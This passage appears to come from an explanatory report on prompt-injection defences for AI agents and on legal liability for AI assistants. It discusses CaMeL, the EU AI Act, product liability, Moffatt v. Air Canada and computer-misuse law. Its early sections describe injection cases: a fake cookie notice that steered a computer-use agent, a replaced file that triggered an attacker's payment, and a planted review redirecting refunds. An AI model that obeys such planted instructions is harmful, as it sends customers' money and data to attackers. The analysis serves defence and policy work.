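The direct cost can be small. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. At those ratios and the GPT-4o mini prices used earlier, an ordinary answer about a delivery would cost the shop about 0.16 cents instead of 0.06. Extra model runs also add delay, since each takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, compared with about 15 for SecureClaw's basic policy check.

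The loss of flexibility is more serious. A CaMeL planner has to foresee every situation, while an ordinary agent decides each step after seeing the last result. Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agents' plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 in simpler tests with ordinary tools, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models.

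Long plans also give attackers more branches to choose from. Many of the plans included a step for closing cookie notices, since these appear on many websites. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the reader's answer led the agent to click on it. The agent arrived at the attacker's website even though it had followed its plan. A policy for this case is hard to write, because a click can close a notice or open a malicious page, depending on what is on the screen.

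Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL researchers list as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. Mistakes can make a policy too loose or too strict. If the shop forgets to mark a field as private, SecureClaw won't protect it. If the shop adds a tool without writing a rule for it, a system that denies everything by default won't let the assistant use it.

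Some tasks can't be done without acting on untrusted text. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked, and the payment request looked like any other. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss of usefulness for FIDES, a similar system, but tracking values can't distinguish a legitimate payment from the attacker's there either, so it can only forbid every payment based on a file or allow them all.

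A customer might send the shop a repairer's invoice for her kettle and ask the shop to pay the account printed at the bottom. The assistant can read the invoice, find the order and prepare the payment. An employee has to check that the account belongs to the repairer by calling the repairer on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

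## Who answers for unintended functions

If the employee skips that call, the shop may pay a fraudster, and someone has to bear the loss. The same is true when the assistant mistranslates the returns deadline and a customer misses it. The law often starts from what a product is for. This works well for a kettle, whose maker knows nearly everything people can do with it, but less well for a product with functions that nobody specified.

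### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

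The purpose therefore depends on what the provider has written, not on what the model can do. A shop that advertises its assistant with the words "ask me anything" has widened the assistant's stated purpose.

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The shop is both, because its own team built the assistant. The model maker is the provider of a general-purpose model. The customer with the broken kettle is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

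Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Under Article 15, the system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, output or performance. Article 15 mentions manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction planted in a review fits the general wording. The protection has to be appropriate to the risks, so one successful injection would not by itself prove that the provider violated the article.

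Using the shop's assistant for coding help is foreseeable misuse, because it is outside the stated purpose and the shop should expect it after the reports about Amazon's Rufus. This has almost no consequences under the Act, because handling returns is not a high-risk use and writing a program doesn't make it one. The shop's main duty is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules and added a ban. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the underlying high-risk obligations have not changed. The table also includes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and new Product Liability Directive, which matter for software.

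| Applies from | Rule | Effect on the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of general-purpose model makers | Applies to its supplier |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities | Applies if the assistant is part of an app |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent | Matters if it can generate images, video or audio |
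| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date | Matters if it injures someone or damages property |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | None for its present purpose |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | Applies if the assistant is part of an app |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | None |

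### Uses that a firm forbids but does not prevent

A firm can forbid a use in its terms of service without preventing it in the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or the examples promote them.

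A firm that consistently excludes a use in all its materials therefore has a good argument that the use is not part of the product's purpose, even if no filter blocks it. However, the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Someone else may then become responsible. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition, anyone who changes an existing system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, with a provider's duties. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer, Scannell of William Fry, who calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company may now be the provider of a high-risk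 system without realising it.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) finds it clear that a company becomes a provider if it builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. It is much less clear whether the company becomes one if its personnel staff rank candidates by hand but have the system summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because few companies could carry out a conformity assessment (the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) every time an employee finds a new use for a chatbot.

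DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that users define the purpose of a general-purpose system because they decide how to use it. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which ties the purpose to the provider's intention. The Commission's draft also places responsibility on a provider that markets its system for everything.

A ban in the terms can have a legal effect even if it prevents nothing. When a system gets a new provider, the old one must normally supply technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a café owner uses the shop's assistant to rank job applicants in 2028, then on a literal reading of Article 25 her request alone might make her the provider of a high-risk system. The shop would not have to help her comply if its terms clearly banned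 such uses. The article makes more sense for companies that deliberately repurpose a product.

The provision also fits agents poorly. Schnurr describes a general-purpose agent, connected to a company's systems, that starts doing work in a high-risk field although nobody deployed it for that. The provision is written for cases where a person changes the purpose, but here the purpose emerged from the agent's own behaviour.

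Updates cause a similar difficulty. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Whether replacing the underlying model counts as one depends on how broadly the provider wrote the initial assessment. Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another, so an update to the first can make the second less reliable even if nobody has changed the second. The shop's assistant has no initial assessment, so there is no legal baseline for judging what a new model has added.

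Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Act doesn't settle who answers for the model itself after someone retrains it. The Commission's guidance treats whoever retrains the model as a new model provider if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence would use far less than that, and writing a system prompt doesn't change the model at all.

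### A ban that covers unspecified functions

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 goes further than the rest of the Act. It covers systems that providers design to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material of real people without their consent. It also covers a system with another purpose if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider can therefore break the law through a function it never specified, advertised or wanted.

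Suppose the shop lets customers upload a photo of their kitchen and see a new kettle in it. An image model that can add a kettle may also be able to make a person in the photo appear naked. According to the explanatory part of the regulation, possible safeguards include refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. They must reflect the state of the art and prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The provider must also respond to misuse it observes or hears about.

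Like the more practical definition of a capability space, this standard allows a small probability of unwanted output. But the regulation doesn't specify how small, and "reproducible" is open to interpretation, since an output that one user can rarely repeat may still recur across many users.

A firm that uses someone else's image system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output isn't a violation.

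### What the Cyber Resilience Act and product liability add

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies supply in the EU, together with the remote processing these products need. A chat window on an ordinary website generally falls outside the Act, but the same assistant inside the shop's phone app would probably be covered. The manufacturer has to assess security risks based on the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, keep the attack surface small and repair vulnerabilities. As of December 2026, only some of the Act's requirements apply, including the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The European Commission has announced practical guidance for the rest in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

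A planted review that redirects refunds could well be such a vulnerability, since the law defines the term broadly. Schnurr describes draft guidance under which a software update may count as a substantial modification if it opens new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely. Giving the app's assistant a refund tool could meet that test, but correcting a spelling mistake would not.

The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and it makes reasonably foreseeable use relevant to whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms, and it can't reduce what it owes the victim because an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

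The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It therefore doesn't cover a customer whose refund went to a stranger, or one whose only harm is a leaked address.

Wrong advice is a harder case. Suppose a customer scalds her hand with a leaking kettle, asks the assistant what to do, and follows advice that makes the burn worse. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court reasoned that the fault lay in the advice and not in the printed paper. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. But software produces an assistant's answer while it runs, so a court could treat a dangerous answer as a defect in the software, though the question remains unsettled.

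### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers can also rely on older law about careless statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. It linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

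The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The same reasoning fits the shop's Polish translation well.

| Condition | Moffatt's case | A wrong deadline in the translation |
|---|---|---|
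| The firm owed the customer care | The airline was selling a flight | The shop sold the kettle |
| The statement was untrue | Claims after travel were not possible | The customer had less time than it stated |
| The firm was careless | It did not show that it had taken care to make the chatbot accurate | Nobody checked the translations |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Customers need not check one part of a website against another | She reads little English |
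| The customer lost money as a result | The fare was higher | She can't return the kettle |

A customer has no reason to know that translation is an unspecified function, so the shop gains little by arguing that nobody intended it. A warning beside each translation might help the shop by making it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the translation alone.

The decision left several questions open. It doesn't bind other courts, and a European court would apply different law. The tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not submit the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have. Moffatt also asked an honest question on a subject the chatbot was meant to cover, whereas the buyer who told Chevrolet's assistant to agree with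 everything could hardly claim to have relied on its one-dollar offer. The tribunal also did not have to decide who answers for an unauthorised payment, or whether a firm can recover its loss from the company that built its chatbot.

### Free computing under computer-misuse and contract law

The best-known rulings on computer misuse concern databases and ordinary websites, and how they apply to someone who uses a support bot for free computing is unsettled. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence plate database. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, not using permitted parts for bad reasons. By that reasoning, a customer who types a programming question into a public chat window has probably committed no offence. A reseller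 who gets past a technical barrier, such as a block on his accounts, is in a weaker position.

British law might lead to a different result. The test is whether the person lacked consent for the kind of access in question and knew he lacked it, so a clear notice in the chat window could matter more there.

Contract law looks more promising for the shop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a US appeals court found in 2022 that collecting data from public profiles probably did not violate the federal computer-misuse law, but later that year a lower court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The shop would have to show that the user had accepted its terms and prove its loss. A single program costs the shop a fraction of a cent, so it would only be worth suing a reseller, who may be in another country and using a false name.

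### Japanese guidance on unintended use

Guidance for developers can address unintended use more directly because it doesn't have to assign liability. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) calls for measures to prevent use outside the intended purpose, and for a product that causes no significant harm if such use happens anyway. AIST's advice on functions the product doesn't need sets a different test.

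| Guidance | What it asks about unintended use | A customer gets a harmless program |
|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025 | Prevent it, and limit the harm if it occurs | Prevention has failed, but the product passes the sample test, which concerns harm |
| AIST, 2025 | Suppress unneeded functions or their results | A quality fault, whether or not it does harm |

The institute's second demand is more useful to the shop, since no restriction in the system prompt is reliable. It also suggests dealing with dangerous answers before harmless ones, which is sensible. The same sample tests cover use within the intended purpose, where an assistant can also do harm.

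The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) applies these ideas to products that are not medical devices, such as health advice chatbots and medication reminders. It warns that unintended use may make such a product function as a medical device. If people start asking a medication reminder whether to change their dose, the developer can't dismiss the risk by pointing to the product description. Its evaluation covers the whole product, including the model, output controls, interface and disclaimers. The guide also acknowledges that criteria for how much safety is enough remain underdeveloped, especially in health care.

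### Dividing responsibility

The argument for holding the model maker responsible is that only it can fix some faults for everyone. One improvement in training can protect thousands of products, while the shop can't inspect the model. The AI Act already requires model makers to tell developers about their models' capabilities and limitations. But the maker doesn't know the shop's refund limit, and if it had to pay for every misuse, it might refuse to supply small businesses.

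The developer controls what can result from a wrong answer, because it chooses the assistant's tools and what they may do. For example, it can build a refund tool without an account field, so that the assistant cannot specify an account. The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger for actions than for statements, because no ordinary program can check every sentence the assistant writes.

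The strongest reason to make the deploying firm answer to the customer is that she dealt with nobody else. The firm chose to replace or supplement its staff with an assistant, profits from it, and can read the conversations. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's transparency guidelines take a similar view, treating as the deployer whoever is responsible for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, who need not have technical control. The objection is that a small shop may pay for faults it could neither see nor repair.

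Users should answer for what they do on purpose. A reseller knows that the shop didn't offer its assistant as a coding service, and nobody else can know his intention beforehand. The competitor who plants an instruction in a review should also answer for it, although he isn't a user. He is the most blameworthy person in the example but often the hardest to find, so a rule that made only him liable would leave most victims without compensation. An ordinary customer who asks for a translation has done nothing wrong and shouldn't bear the risk that it is inaccurate.

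When customers are harmed, it is probably best for the shop to pay them first and then recover its loss from whoever could have prevented the harm. If an outside developer had built the refund tool with an unnecessary account field, the shop could claim against that developer. If the model maker had replaced the model without notice and the new one got the deadline wrong, the shop would have a claim only if its contract promised notice or a stable version. A shop with little bargaining power may not get such a promise and would then bear the cost of a change it couldn't foresee.
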